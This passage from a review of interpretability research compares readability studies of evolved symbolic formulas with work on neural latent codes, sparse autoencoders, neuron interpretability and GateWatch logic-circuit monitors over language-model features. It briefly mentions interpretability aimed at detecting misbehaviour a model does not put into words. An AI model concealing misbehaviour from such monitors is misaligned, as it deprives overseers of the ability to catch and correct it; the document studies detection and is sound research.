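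Copying an expression does not require understanding it. In the expression with four logarithms, log(x) cancels, so x has no effect on the result. The nested expression at the top of the table has no real value when t is between −1 and 1. A participant could miss both facts and still make a perfect copy. The letters did not represent real quantities, because the researchers wanted results that did not depend on a particular subject area.

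The same participants rated how good the view was in 40 scatterplots of pairs of raw columns. Ten of the scatterplots came from the image segment data. Icke and Rosenberg treat the quality of a picture and the readability of its axes as separate, and a two-dimensional evolved code needs both. But they did not show anyone a picture together with the formulas for its axes.

### Answering questions about a formula

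*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* tested understanding more directly, with an online survey in 2020. The researchers generated 1,000 random formulas and wrote two multiple-choice questions about each, one on simulatability and one on decomposability. Each respondent answered four questions of each kind and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. The researchers sent the survey to university departments and posted it on Reddit and Twitter, and received 334 responses, or 2,672 answers.

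In one simulatability question, participants had to find the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is about −1, so the answer is about −41. In a decomposability question, they had to work out how 5√(sin(x − 3.14)) behaves as x goes from −1 to 1. It is bounded but undefined for about half of that range, where the sine is negative.

The researchers then grouped formulas with the same structural features. For each group, they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If 80% of the answers were correct and the average confidence was 0.5, the group scored 40%. A linear model fitted to these results gives the following readability score, in percent:

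score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × consecutive non-arithmetic compositions.

The last term applies when one non-arithmetic operation acts directly on the result of another, as in sin(√x). Applying a single sine to part of an arithmetic formula lowers the score by 4.1 points, since it adds one node, one operation and one non-arithmetic operation. An extra addition, including its new input, lowers the score by 0.9 points. These weights come from people's answers, unlike the complexity score in GP-EMaL.

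The formula from the image data, z = x₁₄ − x₁₇(x₅ + x₉) − x₁₈ + x₂, has 11 nodes and five operations, all arithmetic. Its score is 79.1 − 2.2 − 2.5 = 74.4. A single variable gets the highest possible score, 78.9, so the formula is close to the maximum readability on this scale.

The model is less precise than it appears. It explained about half of the variation between only 73 groups of answers, with an average error of 26%. It also treats the two kinds of question as equally good measures of interpretability. There were too few respondents to fit separate models for experts and beginners.

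### Why the two studies disagree

The memory experiment suggests a much less favourable rating of z. The formula fitted to the experiment's results predicts a difficulty between about 0.5 (average) and 0.8 (slightly above "difficult"), depending on how one divides z into blocks. The two expressions with fractions in the table above have the same size and number of operations as z, so they also score 74.4 on the survey's scale, but only seven people could copy one of them and only two could copy the other.

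Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Six inputs and five operations are a lot to memorise in ten seconds, but someone who can keep looking at the formula only has to do one step at a time, and each step in z is a sum, a difference or a product.

The tasks also penalise different things. The four logarithms reduce the second expression's score to 59.8, although more people copied it than either of the fractions. The nested expression scores only about 49, although 19 people copied it. It is short and easy to write down, but working out its value or where it is undefined takes more thought. (These two scores stretch the model a little, because the survey's formulas contained roots, powers, sines and cosines but no logarithms.)

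The survey's model probably also understates the effect of length. It gives an arithmetic formula with *k* operations a score of 78.9 − 0.9*k*, so a formula would need 44 operations, and therefore 89 nodes, to lose half of the maximum score. The survey provides no evidence about formulas that long, because its trees had a depth of at most four and therefore no more than 31 nodes.

The survey is the more relevant test for someone studying one latent dimension with its formula on the screen. Memory matters more when the reader has to compare several dimensions of a code. Participants in both experiments never had to work with two formulas at once, so the results don't show how hard it would be to understand a code made of 20 short trees.

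### Readers who prefer different formulas

The researchers also used the survey's score to guide an evolutionary search, and compared the results with those of a search that simply minimised size. The formulas found with the score were often slightly longer but contained fewer non-arithmetic operations. At similar positions in the trade-off between accuracy and readability, they usually fitted the data better. The researchers considered them more readable, but did not test this with other people.

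A follow-up, *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021), estimated interpretability separately for each user. While a search for formulas was running, the program showed the user two formulas at a time and asked which was more interpretable. A small neural network learned from the answers to predict the user's preferences from six features of a formula, including the number of constants and of distinct variables. The search then optimized for both accuracy and predicted interpretability. To save the user effort, the program asked about the formulas for which the network's predictions were least certain.

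Virgolin and colleagues tested 61 participants on two real datasets and found that the learned preferences sometimes differed greatly from one user to another. Users also tended to prefer formulas from a search personalised to them over formulas from a search with a general measure. These results support the complaint that no single complexity score suits everyone. But they measured preference, and a person may prefer a formula because it looks tidy without being able to predict its output.

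*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes a system that learns from each user's ratings which interpretable models that person finds helpful. The system's predictions came to match the ratings, but this alone does not show that the ratings reflected what users needed in order to understand a model.

### Short equations that nobody can explain

Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that researchers who search for equations confuse interpretability with sparsity, meaning a compact expression made of familiar functions. They summarised the ideas of interpretability in 16 papers. All 16 relied on sparsity, and only two also considered whether anyone could say what physical mechanism the terms represented.

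Their first example is the equation u = aF − bF², where a and b are positive constants. If F is the force on the end of a beam and u is how far the end moves, an engineer can read the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam stiffening as it bends further. The engineer also knows not to trust the equation for large forces, where it predicts that pushing harder moves the beam less. If F is instead the hours a student spends preparing for a test and u is the student's result relative to the average, the equation is just as short, but it is unclear what the squared term represents or whether the predicted decline is real.

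In another example, a search finds an equation for how a substance's concentration changes over time. Three of its terms describe how the substance flows, spreads out and reacts. The fourth multiplies the concentration by the size of its slope, which doesn't correspond to any known process. This term is short, but a scientist could not explain it without finding a mechanism that would produce it.

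A long formula can also be understood in this way. Rowan and Doostan cite one, full of exponentials, for the energy stored in a stretched material. They consider it interpretable because its role in the theory of materials is clear, and they would say the same of a neural network that took its place. They define a learned model as interpretable if it follows from basic physical principles or fills a known gap in a model that does.

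Rowan and Doostan also point out that Kepler published laws of planetary motion in 1619 without knowing why they held, and that Newton explained them about 70 years later. They conclude that the laws were not interpretable until then. In their view, the laws' brevity still made an eventual explanation more likely, because a later derivation is more likely to produce a short equation than a network.

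The argument is convincing about explanation, but its sense of "interpretable" is narrower than Lipton's. Under Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of the size of its orbit. A reader in 1619 could have used the law to work out that an orbit four times as large takes eight times as long. The law was simulatable before anyone could explain it, which is an advantage over a network that gives the same answers.

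Rowan and Doostan wrote about physics, and their definition would exclude z and most other evolved formulas, along with neural codes for the same images. As their examples also show, the experiments on formulas could not measure whether knowledge about beams or students helps, because people saw only anonymous letters.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can supply some of this background knowledge. *Explaining Genetic Programming Trees using Large Language Models* (Maddigan, Lensen and Xue, 2024) presents a website that evolves codes and lets users ask a chatbot about them. The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, received the formulas, the names of the inputs, the meanings of the operators and the accuracy of a classifier that used the code.

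For the Wine data, the first latent dimension was simply the amount of flavanoids, a group of plant compounds. The second was

s(r(proline − colour)) × r(|−0.595 − colour| + max(−0.822, alcohol)),

where s is the sigmoid and r replaces negative numbers with zero. The website rescales each input. If the range is the usual 0 to 1, the maximum is always the alcohol value and the formula simplifies to

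s(r(proline − colour)) × (colour + alcohol + 0.595).

More alcohol always raises the output. Proline, an amino acid, has no effect unless its rescaled value exceeds the colour intensity. Below that level the first factor stays at 0.5, and above it the factor never exceeds 0.73.

When asked to explain this dimension further, the chatbot listed the three inputs, said that they played a crucial role, and described what each contributes to wine. It did not give the direction of any effect or mention the condition on proline, so a user who relied on its answer could not have predicted how the output would change.

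Another answer was that hue, which neither formula uses, was not considered important for distinguishing the wines. This doesn't follow. The search was not given the types of wine, and it may have left out hue because other inputs carried similar information. For a code based on photographs, the chatbot chose the ten most important pixels mainly by how often and how high up they appeared in the trees, neither of which reliably measures how much a pixel affects the output.

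Maddigan and colleagues checked ChatGPT's answers against the trees and left tests with other people for future work. They reported that some of the answers were entirely fictional. For example, without the background material that the website supplies, ChatGPT explained "GP-Mal" as a transformer for malicious software.

A newer system, presented in *EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025), still made mistakes when it used ChatGPT 4.0 to explain evolved rules for scheduling factory jobs. It described one rule as using transport times and slack, the spare time before a job is due, but slack is not among that rule's inputs. Another rule subtracts the number of queued operations from itself, which always gives zero, and the printed explanation does not mention this. The paper presents such explanations as a way to build trust but reports no test with users.

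Today's language models are much more capable and would probably make fewer of these errors. A program can also catch some of them, for example by comparing the inputs named in an explanation with the leaves of the tree, or the claimed direction of an effect with the derivative. Omissions are harder to catch. One could test whether the explanations help by asking people the survey's questions with and without them.

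### Controlling a latent code with sliders

Experiments on neural codes let people change the latent dimensions and watch what the decoder produces. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed participants two images, each produced from a different latent code. Participants tried to make one image match the other, the target, by moving a set of sliders, one for each latent dimension.

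The researchers expected people to finish more often if they understood what each slider did. They first used two artificial datasets with known true factors. One contained simple shapes that varied in form, size, rotation and position. The other contained curves made by adding a straight line to a wave. Participants had to reach 90% agreement with the target and could skip a task after 30 seconds of active effort.

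All the codes had five dimensions. The researchers compared an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and a "ground-truth" model whose sliders controlled the true factors. The table includes a standard disentanglement score, which is 1 when each dimension follows exactly one factor.

| Data | Code | Disentanglement | Share of tasks completed | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
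| | variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.51 | 6.2 |
| | ground truth | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| Curves | autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| | variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| | ground truth | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 |

Of the 90 online participants in this part of the study, 30 used the sliders, 15 for each dataset, and the rest did a different task. Each of the 30 tried all three codes, which makes the comparison more sensitive. The gap between the autoencoder and the ground truth was large enough to be clear even with so few people.

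Disentanglement therefore seems to matter to users, although the score doesn't capture everything. The two variational autoencoders had the same score, but participants found the one for shapes almost as hard as the ordinary autoencoder and the one for curves almost as easy as the ground truth. Comments from a small pilot study suggest why. For the curves, one slider controlled the slope and another the height, whereas for the shapes, two sliders moved the object diagonally, much like the rotated codes described earlier. The participant could tell what these two sliders did but found the combination confusing.

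The ground-truth model for the curves was a formula. The height of the curve at time t was

z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅),

so the five sliders controlled the slope and height of the line and the size, frequency and starting point of the wave. Participants never saw this formula. Their success rate of 0.83 shows that people can control a code whose dimensions have simple meanings, not that they can read a symbolic mapping.

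The formula also turns a latent code into a curve, which is the reverse of what an encoder does. A person could learn from the sliders that z₁ changes the slope without learning how to calculate z₁ from a given curve. The method cannot test an evolved encoder unless someone supplies a decoder for it.

### A simpler task that failed

The other 60 participants did a task more like those in earlier studies of interpretability. They saw an image or curve and had to decide whether one latent dimension was low, medium or high. To help them, the screen showed either labelled examples of each level or rows of examples in which that dimension gradually changed.

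This task did not reliably distinguish between the codes. With labelled examples of the shapes, participants were right 75% of the time for the ground truth and 61% for the autoencoder. For the curves, they did better with the autoencoder (81%) than with the ground truth (65%). Neither difference met the strict significance threshold that Ross and colleagues set because they ran 435 statistical tests.

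In the pilot study, participants said that they matched the pictures without trying to work out what the dimension meant. The autoencoder sometimes made this easy because its examples of high and low values had little variety. Matching was harder for some of the true factors. For example, a shape rotated by almost a full turn looks nearly the same as one that has hardly rotated, so the highest and lowest values are hard to tell apart. Tests of formulas may have the same problem, since people can answer multiple-choice questions correctly without understanding the model.

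### Handwritten digits

Ross and colleagues then tested the sliders on handwritten digits, where nobody knows the true factors. They assigned 105 online participants to seven codes, 15 to each. One code came from a semi-supervised model, which had used labels during training to give the digit's identity its own dimension. Participants set this dimension with buttons and the others with sliders.

| Code with five continuous dimensions | Share of tasks completed | Reconstruction error |
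|---|---|---|
| autoencoder | 0.38 | 15.5 |
| variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 16.2 |
| variational autoencoder with a penalty for dependent dimensions | 0.62 | 25.4 |
| semi-supervised version of the same | 0.73 | 20.8 |

The code that people controlled best had a reconstruction error about a third higher than the autoencoder's. The higher error might have made the task easier, since a model that can draw fewer different images leaves people fewer to search through. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the model in the third row had an even higher error and a lower completion rate, while the ground-truth curves had no reconstruction error and were the easiest to match. Some of the semi-supervised model's advantage may come simply from having a button for each digit.

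The comparison may understate the semi-supervised model's advantage, because it excludes participants who matched no digits. Only 42% of participants matched at least one digit using an autoencoder with ten dimensions, compared with 88% using the semi-supervised model with ten dimensions. Those who remained completed 35% and 71% of the tasks respectively.

Ten students also tried three of the codes while describing their thoughts. On average, only 20% could name what a given slider of the autoencoder did. With the semi-supervised code, all of them could name at least one slider, and several independently chose the same labels, such as rotation. With the autoencoder, participants often moved one slider at a time and watched whether the agreement score went up. One said this took so little thought that they could have a conversation while doing it. People can therefore complete some tasks without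 understanding the code, so their labels and comments are a useful check on the completion rates.

The students found the larger code harder to understand. On a five-point scale, they rated their agreement that they understood many of the semi-supervised dimensions at an average of 3.6 for the smaller code and 2.4 for the larger one. Ross and colleagues expect the method to become overwhelming with tens or hundreds of sliders.

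### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recently, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGandr*, tried to make image generators easier to control when their codes are large, as these can have 512 or more dimensions. An earlier interface, GANSlider, applies PCA to the whole latent space to reduce such a code to fewer sliders. LatentGandr instead divides the space into neighbourhoods, applies PCA within each, and shows the possible changes as grids of images. Participants recreated images with both interfaces, and the researchers concluded that the local approach improved control and understanding.

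In *DimSteer* (2026), 16 participants edited drafts from a language model, either by moving sliders for automatically discovered style features or by typing ordinary instructions. Both interfaces used the same model, so the study compared two ways of controlling it, neither of which involved formulas.

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) comes closer to testing symbolic descriptions of a learned code. It describes features inside language models in a structured language, similar to the patterns programmers use to search text. The researchers studied how a description's format affected 24 experts' understanding of 12 features. These descriptions indicate which text activates a feature, but they are not formulas that replace the encoder.

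*Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) had a larger sample of 73 people in its main experiment, but they judged solutions to combinatorial problems. An earlier exploratory study with 73 other people found that complexity affected which solutions people considered interpretable.

None of these studies, and apparently no other published experiment, gave people a neural encoder and an evolved formula for the same data and compared how well they could use each. The image segments would suit such an experiment because researchers could ask the same questions about both encoders, such as whether raising the saturation of a particular square would raise or lower the output. One group could have the formula on paper, and another could have the neural encoder with a slider for each input and a live display of its output. A third group would need the same sliders connected to the formula, without seeing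 the formula itself. Otherwise, a difference between the first two groups might come from the sliders rather than the encoders.

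## Evidence from images and language models

Most of the formulas so far have had inputs that a reader could recognise, such as the width of a plot or the alcohol in a wine. In a photograph, each input is the brightness of one pixel. A language model converts each token, a word or piece of a word, into thousands of numbers. A reader may learn almost nothing from a formula over such inputs, even if it is short and exact. Researchers have therefore tried to find larger, meaningful units, either by giving an evolutionary search ready-made image operations or by looking inside a trained network.

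### Formulas over single pixels

Suppose an evolved latent dimension is p₁ + p₂ − p₃, where each p is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its support is three pixels, and its partial derivatives are 1, 1 and −1. If a black picture contains a thin white line that crosses only the first of these pixels, the output is 1. If the line moves one pixel to the right and misses all three, the output is 0. The formula accounts for both outputs exactly, but a person would hardly see a difference between the pictures.

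Single pixels can still work when every picture has the same layout. The photographs in COIL20 each show one centred object, which probably helps explain why a code based on 47 pixels could distinguish 20 objects. However, according to an abstract in *Evo\* 2025* (2025), a conference volume, a standard set of 784-pixel handwritten digits is virtually unsolvable for genetic programming that works from raw pixels without other machine learning components. Neural networks built by beginners exceed 99% accuracy on the same images.

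### Evolving a sequence of image operations

An evolved program can instead use operations that image analysts already understand, such as blurring a picture or finding its edges. Cortacero, McKenzie and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary design of explainable algorithms for biomedical image segmentation*, presented Kartezio, which uses Cartesian genetic programming, the graph-based search described earlier, to build programs from a library of 42 such operations. The user chooses the first step, such as a colour conversion, and often the last, such as a standard method for separating touching cells, so only the remaining steps evolve. The search makes five mutated copies of a program of up to 30 steps, keeps the best, and repeats this 20,000 times.

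One evolved program outlines tumours in stained tissue. It starts from the hue, saturation and brightness of each pixel.

| Step | Operation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | subtract hue from saturation | remove immune cells and other surrounding cells |
| 2 | blur | smooth the result |
| 3 | Laplacian filter | find sudden changes, which mark the tumour's border |
| 4 | black-hat filter | pick out small areas darker than their surroundings |
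| 5 | threshold on brightness | make a separate, rough map of the relevant area |
| 6 | minimum of steps 4 and 5 | discard anything outside that area |
| 7 | fill holes | turn the outline into a solid shape |
| 8 | median filter | clean up the edges |

A reader can work out why step 1 helps, even though it looks as arbitrary as the hue term in the formula z for the image segments. The stains colour the immune cells purple and the tumour cells orange. On the usual scale, purple has a high hue number and orange a low one, so the subtraction darkens the immune cells. A reader can also predict that the step would fail if a laboratory swapped the two colours.

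The program is readable even though each output pixel can depend on many input pixels. After a blur, each pixel depends on a whole neighbourhood, and filling a hole can depend on pixels far away. "Fill holes" describes that step completely, whereas a list of the pixels involved would be useless. For images, readability seems to depend more on familiar operations than on a small number of inputs.

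Cortacero and colleagues compared Kartezio with neural networks on microscope images of nerve cells. A cell counted as found if its predicted and hand-drawn outlines overlapped enough, and the score was the number of cells found divided by the total number found, missed and falsely reported. A method that finds 90 of 100 cells and reports five that don't exist scores 90/105, or 0.86. Kartezio's best score was 0.89, against 0.91 for Cellpose, a neural network trained on all 89 available images. On average, Kartezio matched two other networks with few training images, using six to match Mask R-CNN and three to match StarDist.

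The 0.89 is the best result from many runs, judged on the test images, so a user could not count on getting it. Kartezio also clearly beat Cellpose on nuclei in melanoma tissue, but the comparison was uneven because Kartezio had trained on 12 images from the same collection, while Cellpose was a general-purpose model. One of the programs Kartezio produced had four operations before the fixed final step and processed a 512 by 512 pixel image in 0.01 seconds on a laptop. *Defining the boundaries* (2023), an independent review, also rated Kartezio as comparable to neural methods and stressed how few images it needs.

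Combining programs improved accuracy slightly but made the model much harder to interpret. On 12 test images of tumours, single programs had an average overlap score of 0.85, and the best one scored 0.89. Averaging the outputs of 100 programs raised this to 0.90. Each program is readable, but checking all 100 would be a lot of work for a score only 0.01 higher than that of the best single program. Cortacero and colleagues also warn that not every evolved program will be as intuitive as their examples, especially when the search allows many steps.

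Kartezio outputs outlines rather than a latent code, but a code can be calculated from them. In another experiment, the researchers outlined cells and described each by four numbers: its area and its brightness in three stains. A simple statistical method used these numbers to separate immune cells from their targets with 92.2% accuracy on 153 cells. Anyone can understand such a code if the outlines are right. The outlining program scored only 0.72 on test images, so some of the areas must have been wrong.

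*Optimization of Precipitate Segmentation Through Linear Genetic Programming of Image Processing* (2026) follows the same approach with evolved programs that find precipitates, small particles within a material, in microscope images. The software exports each program as MATLAB code that a person can adjust by hand. One program processes a 3.6-million-pixel image in about two seconds. The paper attributes the programs' readability to their use of well-understood filters instead of new ones built from more basic operations.

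### A wide code with few active dimensions

Language has no comparable library of operations that a search could use to calculate what a sentence means. Researchers have therefore tried to find meaningful units inside language models that already process text well. Neurons, the individual units in a model's layers, were the obvious candidates, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

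A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to separate such mixtures. Its input x is the list of numbers that one layer of the language model computes for one token. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write the SAE in almost the same form as the single-layer autoencoder in the first section, but its latent code z is much longer than x. For Gemma-2-9B, a Google model from 2024, x has 3,584 numbers and a typical z has 16,384. Training instead keeps the code simple by pushing almost all of z to zero for any one token. Researchers call each latent dimension a feature.

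The method assumes that the language model stores concepts as directions that may overlap, as *Methodological disaster zone* explains. For example, a layer of only two numbers could store three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. All three concepts affect the first number, so it has no single meaning. An SAE can give each direction its own feature by taking the dot product of x with each direction and replacing negative results with zero. If only the first concept is present, with a strength of 2, then x is (2, 0), the dot products are 2, −1 and −1, and z is (2, 0, 0). The decoder recovers x exactly.

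If the first two concepts are both present with strength 1, z is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The SAE identifies the right concepts but halves their strengths, so it works best when few concepts occur together.

Sparsity also discourages the rotations that make ordinary latent codes hard to interpret. Rotating the SAE's three directions by 60 degrees would make x = (2, 0) activate two features instead of one, and the decoder would recover only (1, 0).

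Even so, the features depend partly on the random seed. Two SAEs that start from different weights but train on the same numbers learn some of the same features, but each also learns some with no close match in the other. One likely reason is that the language model contains more concepts than the SAE has room for. One run might have a single feature for dogs, while another has separate features for several breeds and leaves out something else. A feature from a single run can be useful, but it may not be a unit that the language model itself uses. Features that recur across seeds are better candidates for such units.

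A language model with random weights has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on one is also a useful baseline. Commonly used summary scores are often too crude to show that an SAE trained on a real model has found anything more sophisticated than this baseline.

### How features get their labels

Training produces features without names, so researchers usually label a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and asking a language model to summarise what they have in common. They can test the label by giving it to another language model and asking it to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

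Liu and Deng point out that even a label that passes this test describes only when a feature is active, not what the feature does. They also cite evidence that these labels are often superficial, and that giving the labelling model more context can make them vaguer.

Liu and Deng read features from the weights instead. A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final internal state with a list of weights for each possible token. Multiplying a feature's decoder weights by those lists, after a standard rescaling, shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, the top tokens include "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", and for another they include "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". The second feature clearly concerns trust, but a reader could not tell from the label "trust" whether the text expresses trust or distrust.

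Liu and Deng counted a feature as meaningful in this sense if its top tokens had similar spellings, the model represented those tokens similarly, and the effect was concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged over all layers, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models met all three criteria. This share depends heavily on the cutoffs, which were set at the median for one layer. In that layer, one feature in eight would pass if the criteria were unrelated, and half would pass if they were identical. The pattern across layers is more reliable because it hardly changed with other cutoffs. In Gemma-2, the share is high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end.

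To test the readings, Liu and Deng set one feature to zero and measured how the model's score for the feature's top token changed. They compared each meaningful feature with another of similar size that was active at the same position. The meaningful feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for meaningful features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. Changing a feature and measuring the effect gives much stronger evidence than a plausible summary of it.

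Features without a recognisable set of tokens can still have a specific role. Some control attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text, and a label such as "legal terms" would not describe that role. When Liu and Deng removed features identified from the weights as specialised in directing attention, the attention pattern typically changed at least 43 times as much as when they removed comparison features.

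### Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAE features capture the information a language model has learned, they should be good inputs for a classifier. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) tested this on 24 tasks, including recognising spam, toxic text and grammatical sentences. A classifier using all 16,384 features averaged 81.66% accuracy. The best of five ordinary classifiers using the layer's original activations averaged 83.84% and was more accurate on 21 of the 24 tasks. The paper also cites a 2025 study of 113 datasets in which SAE features gave no consistent advantage.

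These results show that readability involves a tradeoff. The SAE classifier was about two points less accurate, and storing its encoder took more than 100 times as much memory as storing the best ordinary classifiers. The results don't show that the features are meaningless, since a classifier doesn't need readable inputs.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which published some of the best-known work on SAEs, has also changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on breaking models down completely into interpretable components, but now puts more emphasis on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words.

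### Do single neurons already have one meaning?

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In 2023, researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not even guess what it did. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had drawn the wrong conclusion about neurons. Treating each neuron's positive and negative values separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

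The evidence from image models is similar. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the network with the cat and car neuron, were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Deciding whether a neuron has one job is partly a matter of judgement. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata sees such neurons as expanding to related concepts, but a stricter rater could call them mixtures. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on these judgements and on how many weak responses one counts.

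Examining a neuron's effect on the model's output, as well as what activates it, can reveal what some seemingly unrelated inputs have in common. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description of the text that activates the neuron did not mention the name.

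Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as an average of many Jacobians. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could contribute different concepts in different texts. Facts were also spread over many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

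In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the passages that did not activate it were random text, so a fairly vague description might have been enough. In a harder test, they replaced the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off. They accept that some neurons combine unrelated roles.

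Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, there would still be too many to follow. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron values they studied increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A large model could therefore be decomposable into meaningful parts and still be far from simulatable by Lipton's standard.

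Only about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's result on a standard test of whether it matches verbs to their subjects. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons used as ready-made detectors generally identified harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

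### Boolean circuits over learned features

Spanioli and David's GateWatch combines a neural code with a symbolic mapping by using a short logical rule to make decisions from SAE features. The system first turns each feature into three yes-or-no values: whether it is active at the last token, whether it has been active anywhere in the text, and whether it has been active at least twice. Across the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, this produces about two million values. The rule combines a handful of them with AND, OR, NOT and XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true).

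For example, a spam rule could flag a message if a feature for special offers is active at any token and a feature for personal names is not active at the last token. It would flag "Get your free prize" but not "Thanks, John".

GateWatch can find a rule in three ways. The first is symbolic regression with PySR, restricted to logical operations. The second trains an ordinary classifier, converts it into an equivalent circuit with chip-design software, and removes the parts that matter least. The third trains a network of adjustable gates and then fixes each gate to a single operation. Symbolic regression worked best on average. The table shows its accuracy with at most five gates, alongside the two baselines.

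| Classifier | What it can read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five on original numbers | layer 20, last token | 83.84% |
| All 16,384 SAE features | layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| GateWatch | all layers and tokens | 80.49% |
| GateWatch | layer 20, last token | 74.02% |

The rules in the third row used an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 gates. They were 1.17 points less accurate than the full SAE classifier, a difference that was not statistically significant, but they had access to far more of the language model. With the same access, they were 7.64 points less accurate. The smaller gap is therefore a fair comparison of the finished systems, but it understates the accuracy lost by converting a classifier into a five-gate circuit.

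Another test separates the effect of the rule's form from that of its inputs. Spanioli and David gave the selected features to four standard classifiers, including a neural network. The classifiers' accuracy was between 80.39% and 80.61%, almost the same as the circuits'. Combining the three or four features the system had chosen in a more complicated way did not improve accuracy. Any loss of accuracy comes from using so few features or from choosing the wrong ones.

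The selection method can miss values that are useful only in combination. It ranks each yes-or-no value by how much more often it is true in one class than in the other. Suppose the right answer is yes when exactly one of two independent values is true, and each is true half the time. Each value is then true equally often in both classes and scores zero. The system would probably discard both before the search began, although a single XOR gate combining them would classify every example correctly.

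GateWatch beat the full SAE classifier by an average of 2.57 points on 13 tasks where the answer depends on what a text mentions, such as detecting spam or clickbait. It was 5.58 points worse on 11 tasks that depend on relations between sentences or ideas, such as recognising a paraphrase.

The rules need little memory and computation because GateWatch calculates only the features they use. An average rule takes 26 KiB of memory, compared with about 113 MiB for the full SAE classifier, or about 1.8 MiB if the classifier kept only the features it uses. With 1,000 monitors running at once, the language model kept 97% to 98% of its normal speed. Some of those monitors were artificial, so this test measured speed and not accuracy. The accuracy results come from standard datasets, and Spanioli and David have not yet tested GateWatch on live systems.

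### A readable rule with unclear inputs

Anyone can work out a GateWatch decision by hand in seconds from the yes-or-no values. Rudin's objection to explanations of black boxes doesn't apply to the circuit, which is the classifier itself rather than an approximation of it, but it does apply to the labels, which are approximate explanations of features that a neural network computes. Each yes-or-no value depends on a weighted sum of 3,584 numbers, and each of those numbers depends on the layers below and usually on all the preceding text.

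Some labels make sense in context. One rule that sorts support requests between the IT department and human resources uses an OR gate with two inputs, one of which is labeled "instances of employment discrimination and related legal terms". This label fits the task because a request about discrimination probably should go to human resources.

In other circuits, the feature labels make the rule harder to understand. One circuit recognises grammatical sentences with 80% accuracy, but its three inputs include a feature for financial performance and scientific findings and another for legal terms, neither of which is related to grammar. A circuit for deciding whether a sentence answers a question uses features labelled as intellectual property, social activism, emergencies, technical processes and punctuation. The labels may be wrong, the features may have a second role that the labels miss,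 or the circuits may rely on accidental patterns in the datasets. Examining the logic alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

Rules with more labels are also more likely to contain a wrong one. If each label had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all four labels in a typical rule would be right only about 66% of the time. Spanioli and David acknowledge that a misleading label can cause people to misread an exact rule. They have not tested whether people understand these circuits better than they understand a short list of weighted features.

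An image program like Kartezio's avoids this problem because its operations were defined before the search began, so "fill holes" means the same thing in every program and run. A GateWatch rule refers to numbered features of one SAE. Those numbers would mean nothing for an SAE trained with a different seed, which might also have no equivalent for some of the features.

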